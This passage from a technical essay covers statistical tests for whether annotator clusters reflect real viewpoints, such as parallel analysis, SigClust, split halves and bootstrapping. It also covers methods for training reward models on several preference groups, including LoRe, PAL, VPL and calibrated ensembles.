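Researchers face the same problem when they decide how many factors to keep in a Q study. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it accounts for. An eigenvalue of 1 equals the variation in one person's sort. A common rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule is the default in most statistical software, according to *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020), although it can keep too many components.

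Random sorts also produce eigenvalues above 1, because some people's sorts will resemble one another by chance. With $p$ random sorts of $N$ statements, the eigenvalues reach about

$$\left(1+\sqrt{p/N}\right)^2$$

The study by Zheng and colleagues had 35 sorts of 140 statements. If all 35 people had sorted the statements at random, random matrix theory implies that the largest eigenvalue would be about 2.25 and that about 45% of the eigenvalues would exceed 1. The rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 would therefore keep 15 or 16 factors from random data.

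Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed cutoff with a comparison:

1. Shuffle each person's scores among the statements, separately for each person. This keeps the shape of the grid but removes any real resemblance between people.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat this many times.
3. Keep the largest factor if its eigenvalue is higher than the largest eigenvalue in 95% of the shuffled datasets.
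4. Compare the second-largest eigenvalue with its shuffled counterparts in the same way, and continue until one fails.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied parallel analysis to AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the usual rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 would have kept a second factor. Parallel analysis kept only one, because the 95th percentile in the shuffled data was 1.92.

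Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, cite simulations in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate, although when it erred, it kept too many factors about 65% of the time. They also describe a problem called shadowing, in which one very large factor hides smaller ones. Suppose a shared idea of a good answer accounts for half the variation in each of 35 people's sorts. The remaining noise then reaches only about 1.13, but parallel analysis still requires later factors to exceed about 2.25. A developer can subtract the large factor before testing the next one, but Dobriban and Owen found that this can keep too many factors, so they also raised the threshold. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that existing versions of parallel analysis are still sensitive to large factors.

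Small minorities can be undetectable even without shadowing, so a failed test doesn't show that a minority viewpoint is absent. If $m$ people each load 0.5 on a viewpoint and have nothing else in common, its true eigenvalue is $1 + 0.25(m-1)$. With 35 sorts of 140 statements, a true eigenvalue has to exceed $1+\sqrt{35/140} = 1.5$ to be distinguishable from noise. Three people sharing a viewpoint would only just reach that threshold. Five would have a true eigenvalue of 2, which would appear in the data as about 2.5.

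A single large factor can pass the test but may show only that people broadly agree, so evidence of distinct viewpoints requires at least two factors, or one factor with people at both ends. Zheng and colleagues used parallel analysis and a plot of the eigenvalues to choose their three factors. The smallest factor was also the most sensitive to removing one participant.

### Five factors from fourteen people

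In *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (Gorichanaz, 2025), 14 design professionals sorted 39 statements about why a team might launch a product that goes against users' needs. Gorichanaz used the simpler rule and kept all five factors with eigenvalues above 1.

Under the same theory, 14 random sorts of 39 statements would typically produce about six eigenvalues above 1. The five factors accounted for 75% of the variation, compared with the 60% that Gorichanaz cites as a common minimum. But the five largest components of random data would also account for about 60%, so meeting that minimum is very weak evidence that the factors are real. Some of the five probably are, but neither the number of eigenvalues above 1 nor the share of variation shows how many.

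The fourth factor had only one defining sort, although the guidance that Gorichanaz cites recommends at least two. Its typical ranking is therefore just one person's sort. That person described a project whose business structure was fixed before the design work began. This experience may well be common, but a factor counts as a viewpoint only if people share it, and one sort can't show that they do. A developer who trained a reward model on such a factor would be training it on one annotator's judgments.

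### Null data

To test clusters found in labels, a developer should first run the whole procedure on data that contains no clusters. One way to make such data is to shuffle the recorded choices for each comparison among the people who judged it. This preserves how people split on every comparison but removes any consistency in who sided with whom. If the real clusters are no tighter than those in most of the shuffled datasets, there is no reason to continue. The developer has to choose the number of clusters again for each shuffled dataset, because picking the number that fits best can make clusters look tighter by chance.

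The shuffling test is fairly easy to pass because it rules out only the possibility that annotators are interchangeable. Data from people who differ only by degree would also pass. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) describes a null model that genetics researchers avoid because it is so likely to be rejected on real data.

A stricter test, called SigClust, compares the data with a single normal distribution. Huang and colleagues describe the steps:

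1. Split the real data into two clusters, and divide the variation within the clusters by the total variation.
2. Estimate how much people vary in each direction.
3. Simulate many datasets from one normal distribution with the same variances.
4. Split each simulated dataset in two and calculate the same ratio.
5. Reject the single distribution if the real ratio is lower than nearly all the simulated ones.

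*Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) proves that SigClust can detect two real groups under a fairly broad range of conditions. But *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) points out that SigClust is strictly a test of whether the data is normal. If people are spread evenly between two extremes, cutting them in half explains 75% of the variance, more than the 64% for a normal distribution, even though there is no gap between the halves. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) reduces this problem by comparing the data with a single-peaked distribution that doesn't have to be normal.

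SigClust can also miss a minority. Suppose 10% of annotators form a group whose average is three standard deviations from everyone else's. A correct split between the two groups explains only 45% of the variance, less than an arbitrary cut through one normal distribution would. If the groups were equal in size and the same distance apart, the split would explain 69%. A developer looking for small groups should first try the test on simulated minorities to learn which ones it could detect.

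The test is simpler when the groups are not derived from the labels. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests demographic groups by dividing agreement within a group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group has its own perspective. The method then shuffles people's group memberships, leaves the labels in place, and measures how often a random group agrees as much. Standard tests are unreliable here because they assume that labels are independent, but labels from the same person or on the same item are related.

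A developer could use this test for viewpoints from a Q study if annotators completed the Q sort before labeling. It would be misleading for clusters found in the same labels, because the algorithm groups people who agree. Almost any random group would agree less than such a cluster, even if the original labels were noise. Testing many groups will also produce some false positives, so Prabhakaran and colleagues report their results with and without correcting for this.

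### Split halves

Another test is to split the comparisons in half, cluster the annotators separately on each half, and check whether the same people end up together. If everyone judged the same 60 comparisons, each half would have 30. Splitting the annotators instead shows whether different people produce clusters with similar preferences.

Splitting the comparisons in half can show whether a cluster depends on a few unusual prompts, and splitting the annotators in half can show whether it depends on a few unusual people, so both splits are needed. Zabala and Pascual report that when Fairweather divided Q studies into subsamples, the interpretation could change considerably if there were more than two factors or if few people defined a factor.

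Slices of a continuous scale can also survive these splits. If people's scores from the two halves of the comparisons have a correlation of $\rho$, the share who fall on the same side of the mean both times is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

If people's scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.8 between two halves of the data, about 80% of people will fall on the same side of a median cut in both halves. Most of those who switch sides will be close to the cut. Agreement between split halves is therefore good evidence that the clusters aren't just noise, but it isn't good evidence that people form distinct groups rather than differing by degree.

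### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on the particular people in a study. Zabala and Pascual draw a new sample of the same size from the participants, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all. They rerun the Q analysis on this sample, then repeat both steps thousands of times.

Zabala and Pascual tested the bootstrap on a well-known dataset in which nine people sorted 33 statements about democracy, using three factors and 2,000 bootstrap samples. The standard analysis treated all nine sorts as defining a factor. In the bootstrap, seven people defined their usual factor more than 80% of the time, but the other two did so only 72% and 59% of the time. Zabala and Pascual suggest treating anyone between about 20% and 80% as an ambiguous representative of a factor. One of the two ambiguous people was among only three who defined the third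 factor, so any description of that factor should be cautious.

The bootstrap also gives each statement its own margin of error, whereas the standard formula gives every statement on a factor the same one. These separate margins can show that a statement that seems distinctive has an unstable position.

Factors can swap places or reverse their signs between samples, so the bootstrap matches them to the original factors each time. It also extracts the same number of factors from every sample, so the results show how firmly people and statements belong to the chosen factors, but not whether the researcher chose the right number. Zabala and Pascual don't resample the statements, because each ranking only makes sense as a whole. The bootstrap therefore can't show which factors would have emerged from a different set of statements.

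In one set of simulations, the estimates were highly accurate with 45 or more participants. *Risk communication and adaptive behaviour in flood-prone areas of Austria* had only 20 participants and used 5,000 repetitions. More repetitions make the calculation more precise, but they can't make up for having too few participants.

A developer can also test the clusters by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data, clustering it again, and recording how often each pair of annotators ends up together. If the clusters are segments of a continuous scale, annotators near a boundary will often be grouped with different people from one run to the next.

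### Stability over time

The tests so far can all use labels from one session, in which a passing mood or a misread instruction could affect every answer. To check for this, the developer can ask the same people to judge equivalent comparisons a few weeks later, then assign each person to one of the original clusters using only the new labels.

The share of annotators who return to their old cluster should be compared with the share expected by chance, particularly when one cluster is large. In the sexism-detection study by Mohammadi and colleagues, the three English clusters had 75, 224 and 49 annotators. If annotators were randomly reassigned to clusters of those sizes, about 48% would return to their old cluster. A return rate of 70% would be only 42% of the way from chance to perfect stability.

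### Predicting labels that the clusters have not seen

Prediction is the most important test if the clusters will be used for training, because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. Before clustering, the developer should set aside some of each person's labels and make every decision, including the number of clusters, without them. The developer can then use each cluster's remaining labels to predict its members' held-out choices.

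Even if clustering beats a pooled model, the developer should also compare the clusters with random groups of the same sizes, which match the clusters only in the amount of training data. Belay and colleagues didn't include random groups among their baselines, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from grouping similar people.

The clusters should also be compared with a continuous model, which gives each person a position on one or more scales. If annotators fall into two types, one scale will predict about as well as two clusters, since it can place everyone near one of two points. If they differ by degree, the scale should predict better, because splitting a normal distribution in half discards 36% of the variance.

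A developer can also look for differences inside each cluster. If the cluster is a real type, its most extreme members in the training data are extreme mainly by chance, so their held-out choices should be like those of the other members. If the cluster is instead one half of a single normal distribution, the more extreme half of its members will average 1.27 standard deviations from the overall mean and the milder half 0.32, so the two groups' held-out choices should differ clearly.

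Plotting people's positions and looking for two peaks is less reliable. Two equally large groups with normal distributions produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and noisy measurements can hide the gap between them. For example, suppose one group picks the longer answer 35% of the time and the other 65%. The groups are 4.4 standard errors apart with 50 comparisons per person, which makes them easy to see, but only two apart with 10, so the peaks merge.

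### Annotators' own words

Clusters can predict choices without reflecting values, for instance if one group always picks the longer answer to save effort. Asking people to explain their choices can help reveal this. Q researchers routinely collect such explanations, as *Perspectives of general dental practitioners on preventive, patient-centred, and evidence-based oral healthcare* describes. Gorichanaz instead asked participants for a story from their own work. Ten of the 14 gave one, but some factors had little or no useful testimony.

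A researcher who knows which cluster each person belongs to can easily read their explanations selectively. It would be better to give outsiders the explanations without cluster names and ask them to match each one to a cluster description. Annotators could also choose the description that fits them best. They should see all the descriptions at once, because many people would accept a vague and flattering one on its own.

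If 30 annotators each try to pick their own cluster's description out of three, guessing would produce 10 correct matches on average, and 15 or more only about 4% of the time. If annotators don't recognize themselves in the descriptions, the clusters may still be useful for prediction, but the developer has less reason to call them viewpoints.

### Strict and lenient annotators

The main alternative explanation for clusters in ratings or yes-or-no labels is leniency. Some people apply a label more readily than others, even when they agree about which items deserve it most. Leniency is usually stable, so clusters caused by it can pass every test above except the comparison with a continuous model.

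The three English clusters that Mohammadi and colleagues found, whose annotators called an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist, look much like slices of a single continuous trait. The published averages and spreads imply that the clusters account for about 63% of the variation in how often annotators called tweets sexist, while the best three-way cut of a normal distribution would account for 81%. The average silhouette score was 0.43, but cutting a single normally distributed trait in two gives about 0.55 even though it contains no groups. Their clusters used more than one feature, which tends to lower the score, so the fair comparison would be with simulated annotators clustered in the same way.

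For Spanish, the silhouette score favored two clusters, but the researchers chose three. They did so partly because the average distance between a person's share of yes answers and their cluster's average fell from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points. This distance would also fall if people varied continuously and were divided into three groups instead of two.

They also repeated the clustering without the share of yes answers. The English clusters still overlapped substantially with the originals, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, but the Spanish ones scored only 0.14. Leaving out the share doesn't remove the effect of leniency, because the researchers kept entropy, which is calculated from the same share. Someone who says yes 20% of the time has the same entropy as someone who says it 80% of the time, so the new clusters could mix the strictest people with the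 most lenient.

A better approach is to subtract each person's average rating from their ratings. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chi and Dev, from the invented Q study, rate four answers from 0 to 10 by how bad they are. Two answers leave out a warning and two are too long.

| | No warning 1 | No warning 2 | Too long 1 | Too long 2 | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
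| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Chi | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

An algorithm that groups the original ratings by distance will put Ana with Chi and Ben with Dev, because the two people in each pair are equally strict. Subtracting each person's average rating first will make it put Ana with Ben and Chi with Dev, because the two people in each of these pairs object to the same things. A forced Q sort doesn't need this step, since everyone's scores already have the same average.

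The English sexism clusters could not keep their present form after this adjustment, because they depend so heavily on how often people said yes. The adjustment would leave only the information about which tweets each person flagged, and only the six people in the same group labeled the same tweets. Someone may also say yes often because their group received more sexist tweets. Comparing each person's share of yes answers with that of the other five in their group would separate strictness from the content of the tweets.

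Subtracting averages works less well for yes-or-no labels. Suppose two people rank every item's severity identically, but one flags the worst half and the other only the worst quarter. Their labels have a correlation of 0.58, even though the two people differ only in their threshold for flagging. Since a correlation already ignores averages, subtracting them can't fix this. The developer should instead fit a model with a separate threshold for each person, then look for clusters in the variation that the thresholds don't explain.

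Comparisons between two answers largely avoid the problem, because annotators have to pick one however strict they are. But a preference for longer or more cautious answers can cause the same problem, and a developer can test for this by including that preference in the continuous model.

Removing leniency is a mistake when strictness reflects a person's values. Someone may flag more answers because they believe a chatbot should refuse whenever there is a serious risk, while someone else may think adults should decide for themselves. Subtracting their averages would erase this disagreement. To check whether strictness reflects values or just how someone uses the rating scale, the developer could have both people rate something unrelated, such as the grammar of the answers. If the stricter person is just as strict about grammar, they probably just use the scale differently. The developer could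 also ask how many harmless requests a chatbot should refuse to prevent one harmful answer. If strict annotators consistently accept more refusals, their strictness reflects a real preference, and the developer should keep it as a continuous measure even if no separate clusters remain.

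## Training reward models on several viewpoints

Once the clusters have passed these tests, a developer can train a cluster-aware reward model, which scores responses separately for each cluster. The benefit depends on how strongly the clusters disagree and how reliably the developer can assign people to them.

In the 58% example, one cluster, with 60% of the people, picks answer A 90% of the time, and the other picks it 10% of the time. A pooled model does best by predicting A for everyone, which is right 58% of the time, while a model given each person's cluster is right 90% of the time. Reward models train on log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Giving the model the clusters cuts this loss from 0.68 to 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

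The gain shrinks quickly when people are put in the wrong cluster. If 20% of each camp are misplaced, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The loss worsens more, rising back to 0.68, because the model makes confident wrong predictions for the misplaced people. By this measure, the clusters are no better than pooling. If the training data contained the same proportion of misplaced people, the model would learn to make less confident predictions, and the loss would be 0.57.

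### One model per cluster, or one model with several outputs

The simplest design repeats the standard recipe for each cluster. If $C_k$ is the set of comparisons that members of cluster $k$ labeled, and $y^+$ is the response they chose over $y^-$, the loss for that cluster's reward model $r_k$ is

$$L_k = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in C_k} \ln \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

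The drawback of training a separate model for each cluster is that the clusters share no data. Each model has to learn even universal preferences, such as that an answer should address the question, from its own cluster's labels. A cluster that supplied 10% of the labels would estimate these preferences with about three times the error of a single model trained on all the labels, so the minority groups this design is supposed to help get the least accurate models.

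A shared model with one output per cluster avoids most of this. One network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, and each cluster has its own weights for those numbers, so that $r_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot h(x,y)$. The developer minimizes

$$\sum_k L_k + \lambda \sum_k \lVert w_k - \bar w \rVert^2$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the clusters' weights. The penalty keeps the clusters alike unless their labels give a reason for them to differ. With $\lambda = 0$ they are free to diverge, and with a very large $\lambda$ the result is a pooled model. If held-out labels favor a very large $\lambda$, the clusters probably aren't worth separating.

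This design also adds few weights per cluster. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes $h$ from an existing reward model, which produces 4,096 numbers per response. At that size, each extra cluster adds 4,096 weights instead of another language model.

The earlier standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$ for one weight, with $n$ comparisons, gives a rough guide to which weights to fit separately for each cluster. Suppose two equal clusters have true weights $\delta$ above and below the average. A pooled estimate has an expected squared error of $\delta^2 + 4/n$. Separate estimates have $8/n$, because each uses half the comparisons, so they are more accurate only if $\delta > 2/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 comparisons, that threshold is 0.02, which a real difference should easily exceed, but with 100 it is 0.2. Where the clusters agree, fitting them separately doubles the expected squared error.

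### Fitting clusters and rewards together

Both designs require a decision about every annotator, including those whose labels fit two clusters almost equally well. A mixture model gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster instead, and learns these probabilities along with the rewards. If $\pi_k$ is the share of people in cluster $k$, and $\Delta_{k,ij}$ is the lead that cluster $k$'s reward model gives to the response person $i$ chose in comparison $j$, the loss is

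$$-\sum_i \ln \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \sigma(\Delta_{k,ij})$$

The product covers all of one person's labels, so the developer needs to know which labels came from the same person. The usual way to minimize the loss is expectation–maximization, or EM, which alternates between two steps:

1. **Expectation.** Holding the reward models fixed, calculate the probability that each person belongs to each cluster:

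$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \sigma(\Delta_{k,ij})}{\sum_l \pi_l \prod_j \sigma(\Delta_{l,ij})}$$

2. **Maximization.** Retrain each cluster's reward model on everyone's labels, weighting person $i$'s labels by $\gamma_{ik}$. Then set $\pi_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ across people.

In the 58% example, someone who has chosen A once belongs to the larger camp with probability 0.54/0.58 = 0.93. If they then choose B on an equivalent comparison, the probability falls back to 0.60, the larger camp's share of the population, because an A followed by a B is equally likely from either camp. If they choose A again instead, the probability rises to 0.99.

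Those probabilities use the true values, which the developer doesn't have at the start. Suppose the developer guesses that the clusters are equally large and pick A 70% and 30% of the time. If many people each make three independent choices on equivalent comparisons, EM improves the guess as follows:

| | Share of people in cluster 1 | Cluster 1 picks A | Cluster 2 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 70% | 30% |
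| After one round | 57% | 86% | 21% |
| After two rounds | 58% | 90% | 14% |
| Eventually | 60% | 90% | 10% |

At least three choices from each person are needed here because there are three unknowns. Two choices per person give only two independent facts, the share of people who chose A twice and the share who chose it once, so many different mixtures would fit the data equally well.

The result also depends on the starting point. If both clusters start at 58%, every annotator fits them equally well, both models are retrained on the same weighted labels, and the clusters never separate. Less extreme starting points can still lead to a mediocre solution, so a developer should try several, including the clusters that passed the earlier tests. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO uses the same procedure to train a language model for each type of user. Shirali and colleagues object that EM makes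 training considerably more complex and isn't guaranteed to find the right types.

### People between the clusters

Some people hold a blend of viewpoints, and a model can represent them by giving each person weights on a few shared rewards. Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe (short for low-rank reward modeling), learns $B$ shared reward functions and gives person $i$ a set of nonnegative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The person's score for a response is $w_i \cdot R(x,y)$, where $R$ lists the shared rewards. The loss is

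$$\sum_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i} -\ln\sigma\big(w_i\cdot(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the set of comparisons that person labeled. Dividing by its size stops the most prolific annotators from dominating.

Suppose one shared reward is higher for answers with warnings and another is higher for shorter answers. A long answer with a warning scores 3 and 0 respectively, and a short answer without one scores 0 and 2. Ana, from the invented Q study, might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the long answer would lead by 2.5 and she would choose it 92% of the time. Chi, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, would choose it 27% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would be indifferent. Clustering is the special case in which each person has a weight of 1 on one reward and 0 on the rest. Since weights cannot be negative, two opposite viewpoints need two shared rewards.

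Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use distances instead. Each person has an ideal point $a_i$, which is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. With $f$ for a learned map of responses and ideal points, the model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\lVert f(B) - f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(A) - f(a_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded choices, or a similar loss. Political scientists have long used such models to place legislators and voters, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. They suit preferences for a middle value. If one prototype likes answers of 100 words and another likes 500, a person with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 likes 200. In LoRe, blending "shorter is better" with "longer is better" gives one or the other, never a preference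 for 200 words, unless one of the shared rewards already peaks at a medium length.

Variational preference learning, or VPL, infers a description of each user instead of storing fixed weights. In the version by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, a network called an encoder reads several comparisons that one person has labeled. It returns a probability distribution $q$ over a list of numbers, $z$, that summarizes the person. The reward model then takes $z$ as an extra input, and training minimizes

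$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_i)}\big[-\ln\sigma(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z))\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_i)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

The second term penalizes descriptions that differ from a standard distribution $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from memorizing people. If this penalty is too strong, the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, and VPL becomes a pooled model. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues observed this failure, called posterior collapse, in the longer simulated control tasks in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

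### Results with simulated users

These methods achieve their largest gains on people who don't exist. The table shows how often each model predicted held-out choices correctly.

| Method | Data | Simulated users | Pooled model | Method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Pets, disputed pairs only | 2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| VPL | UltraFeedback-P | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| VPL | UltraFeedback-P | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
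| PAL | Pick-a-Filter | 2 groups | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| LoRe | PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 2,000 | 86.4% | 93.8% |

The choice of comparisons inflates some of these gains. In UltraFeedback-P, one simulated user always picks the more helpful response and another the more honest one, and Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. Because the users disagree on every remaining pair, a pooled model can't beat 50% accuracy. On the full Pets data, which includes pairs that both users rank the same way, the pooled model scores 94.9% and the gain shrinks from 37 points to 5.

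The simulated groups are also unusually clear-cut. Chen and colleagues built Pick-a-Filter by adding color filters to real image comparisons, so that each group favored its own filter. In another test, simulated users answered according to personas, such as an interest in art or in math. PAL reached 100% accuracy once it had as many prototypes as personas, but the test had 10,000 users per group and 1,000 answers per user.

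In the LoRe simulation, when users are very diverse, each mostly follows one of ten existing reward models. When Bose and colleagues made the users more alike, LoRe's advantage over pooling fell from 7.4 points to 2.8. These results show that the methods can recover the kind of differences they assume, but not whether real annotators differ in that way.

### Results with real annotators

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on real comparisons of Reddit summaries, known as the TL;DR data. It predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, which amounts to a pooled model, 59.7% with five, and 59.5% with ten.

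They attribute the small gain to the data. OpenAI gave its summary labelers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers, which would remove most differences in viewpoint before training. The same may be true of Pick-a-Pic, the set of image comparisons used to build Pick-a-Filter. When different people labeled the same training pair, they disagreed only about 6% of the time. Both datasets are therefore poorly suited to finding distinct viewpoints, and the small gain doesn't show that PAL would fail on a more varied group of labelers.

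Bose and colleagues compared all three methods on TL;DR and on PRISM. Half the people in each dataset helped train the shared parts of the model. The other half were new to the model, which had to place them from a few labels. The table gives average accuracy across both halves.

| Data | People | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 labels per training annotator | 40 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
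| TL;DR, 150 labels per training annotator | 40 | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, about 4 labels per person | 1,286 | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% |

On TL;DR, most of the advantage disappears with more data. With 50 more labels per person, LoRe's lead over the pooled model falls from 5.6 points to 2.8, PAL's falls from 4.5 to 0.4, and VPL drops below the pooled model. Each annotator supplied about 4,000 labels, half of which were available for training, so even the larger experiment used less than a tenth of them. A pooled model trained on all of them may well catch up with LoRe.

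The PRISM result is much more impressive. LoRe scored 71.0% on new people, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL. PAL and VPL probably did badly on new people because they overfitted. Each had more than 2 million adjustable parameters, far more than LoRe, and only about 2,500 training comparisons.

It is still surprising that about four labels per person could add ten points, because by the earlier calculation even six comparisons give little information about a person's preference on the most divisive known feature. Part of the gain could come from LoRe fitting shared preferences better than the pooled baseline did. A developer can check this by shuffling annotator identities among the labels and retraining LoRe. Any advantage that remains is not due to differences between people.

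Work from 2026 has not settled whether personalized methods help. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) calls the evidence mixed, because several groups report gains while others find that models without personalization often match or beat personalized ones. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared PAL, LoRe, VPL and similar methods on XRec, a benchmark where the same users appear repeatedly. VPL was the strongest of the methods that break rewards into shared parts, the reverse of its ranking on PRISM. A ranking model that needed no labeled comparisons from the user did equally well on all three datasets. However, XRec measures word overlap with a reference text, which only roughly approximates what a person would choose.

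Larger reward models don't solve the problem by themselves. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what suits a particular user. The 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 scored 66% to 75%, depending on the subject, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored 63% to 67%.

### Reproducing disagreement without annotator identities

Many datasets record how annotators split but not who chose what. A developer can't recover the true groups from such data, as explained earlier, but can still train models that reproduce the split.

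Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do this with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Each model votes for the response it scores higher. The ensemble's share for A is

$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the squared difference between this share and the true share of annotators who prefer A is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. In the 58% example, a model that prefers A with a weight of 0.58 and a model that prefers B with a weight of 0.42 would together match the split perfectly. They would match it equally well whether the annotators formed two camps or all leaned weakly toward A. Calibration is therefore not evidence that the models in the ensemble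 correspond to groups of people.

The researchers prove that an ensemble needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ members, for much the same reason that opinion polls work with small samples. If the developer could draw $k$ annotators at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five members would therefore guarantee $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), so the researchers build the ensemble step by step, training each new reward model on the errors that remain.

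These ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model. This is easy to achieve because a single model's vote is always 100% or 0%, so even a perfect one would be off by 42 points on the 58% comparison. A Bradley–Terry model could express 58% as a probability. The ensemble's main advantage is that each member ranks all responses consistently, so a developer could train a separate language model on each member's rankings.

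Another approach keeps a single reward model but has it predict how much people's opinions of a response vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean score $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

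The loss is the usual log loss, and its target is the share of annotators who chose each response. Comparisons alone can't determine the scores, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researchers fix this with two anchor labels, one recording whether a response passes a low quality threshold and the other whether it passes a high one.

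Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. If a second response's chances are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2, so opinions of it vary more.

The method did better than its competitors on four datasets with split votes, and language models trained with it also improved. But the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, not from annotators. Each label is a single quality score for one response, so the labels don't record disagreement between people. The predicted spread could partly reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict.

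A simpler fix changes only the loss. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a margin from the score difference, which pushes the scores of two responses further apart when people would agree about them. The margin is 1 for a unanimous choice, 0 for an even split and 0.16 for a 58–42 split. To estimate the split, a language model simulated ten judgments per comparison. On test items with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the expected split rose from 0.57 to 0.63. This is weak evidence about real disagreement, because the test had only 150 items and the expected splits came from three people estimating how ten others would vote.

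Kalra and colleagues' method uses anonymous comparisons to find directions in which people's preferences might differ, then places new users along them. For each comparison, it subtracts a numerical summary of the rejected behavior from a summary of the chosen one, then runs principal components analysis on the differences. Swapping which behavior was chosen only flips the sign of the difference, and this analysis treats opposite directions alike. The directions therefore mostly describe how the behaviors vary, and nearly all the information about preferences comes from the new user's answers. Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robot control, not text.

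### Why direct training discards disagreements

Shirali and colleagues asked whether training directly on comparisons, as in direct preference optimization, could produce the language model with the highest average reward across several types of user. They chose the average because comparisons show only the differences between one type's rewards for different responses. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards would not change its choices, but it could change which type has the lowest reward, and so change the result of a method like MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest reward.

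Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator. One gives A a lead of 2 over B, and the other gives it a lead of −1, so the average lead is 0.5. The first type chooses A 88% of the time and the second 27%, or 57.5% overall. Ordinary direct training treats this as a lead of ln(0.575/0.425) = 0.30, which is below the true average of 0.5.

Looking only at cases where both types agree gives the right answer. Both choose A with probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.237, and both choose B with probability 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.087. The ratio is 2.72, or $e^1$, and 1 is the sum of the two leads. In general, for types with leads $d_u$,

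$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = e^{\sum_u d_u}$$

Dividing the logarithm of this ratio by the number of types gives the average lead. Training on unanimous comparisons is therefore consistent, meaning that unlimited data would lead to the right model, but in this example it discards 68% of the comparisons.

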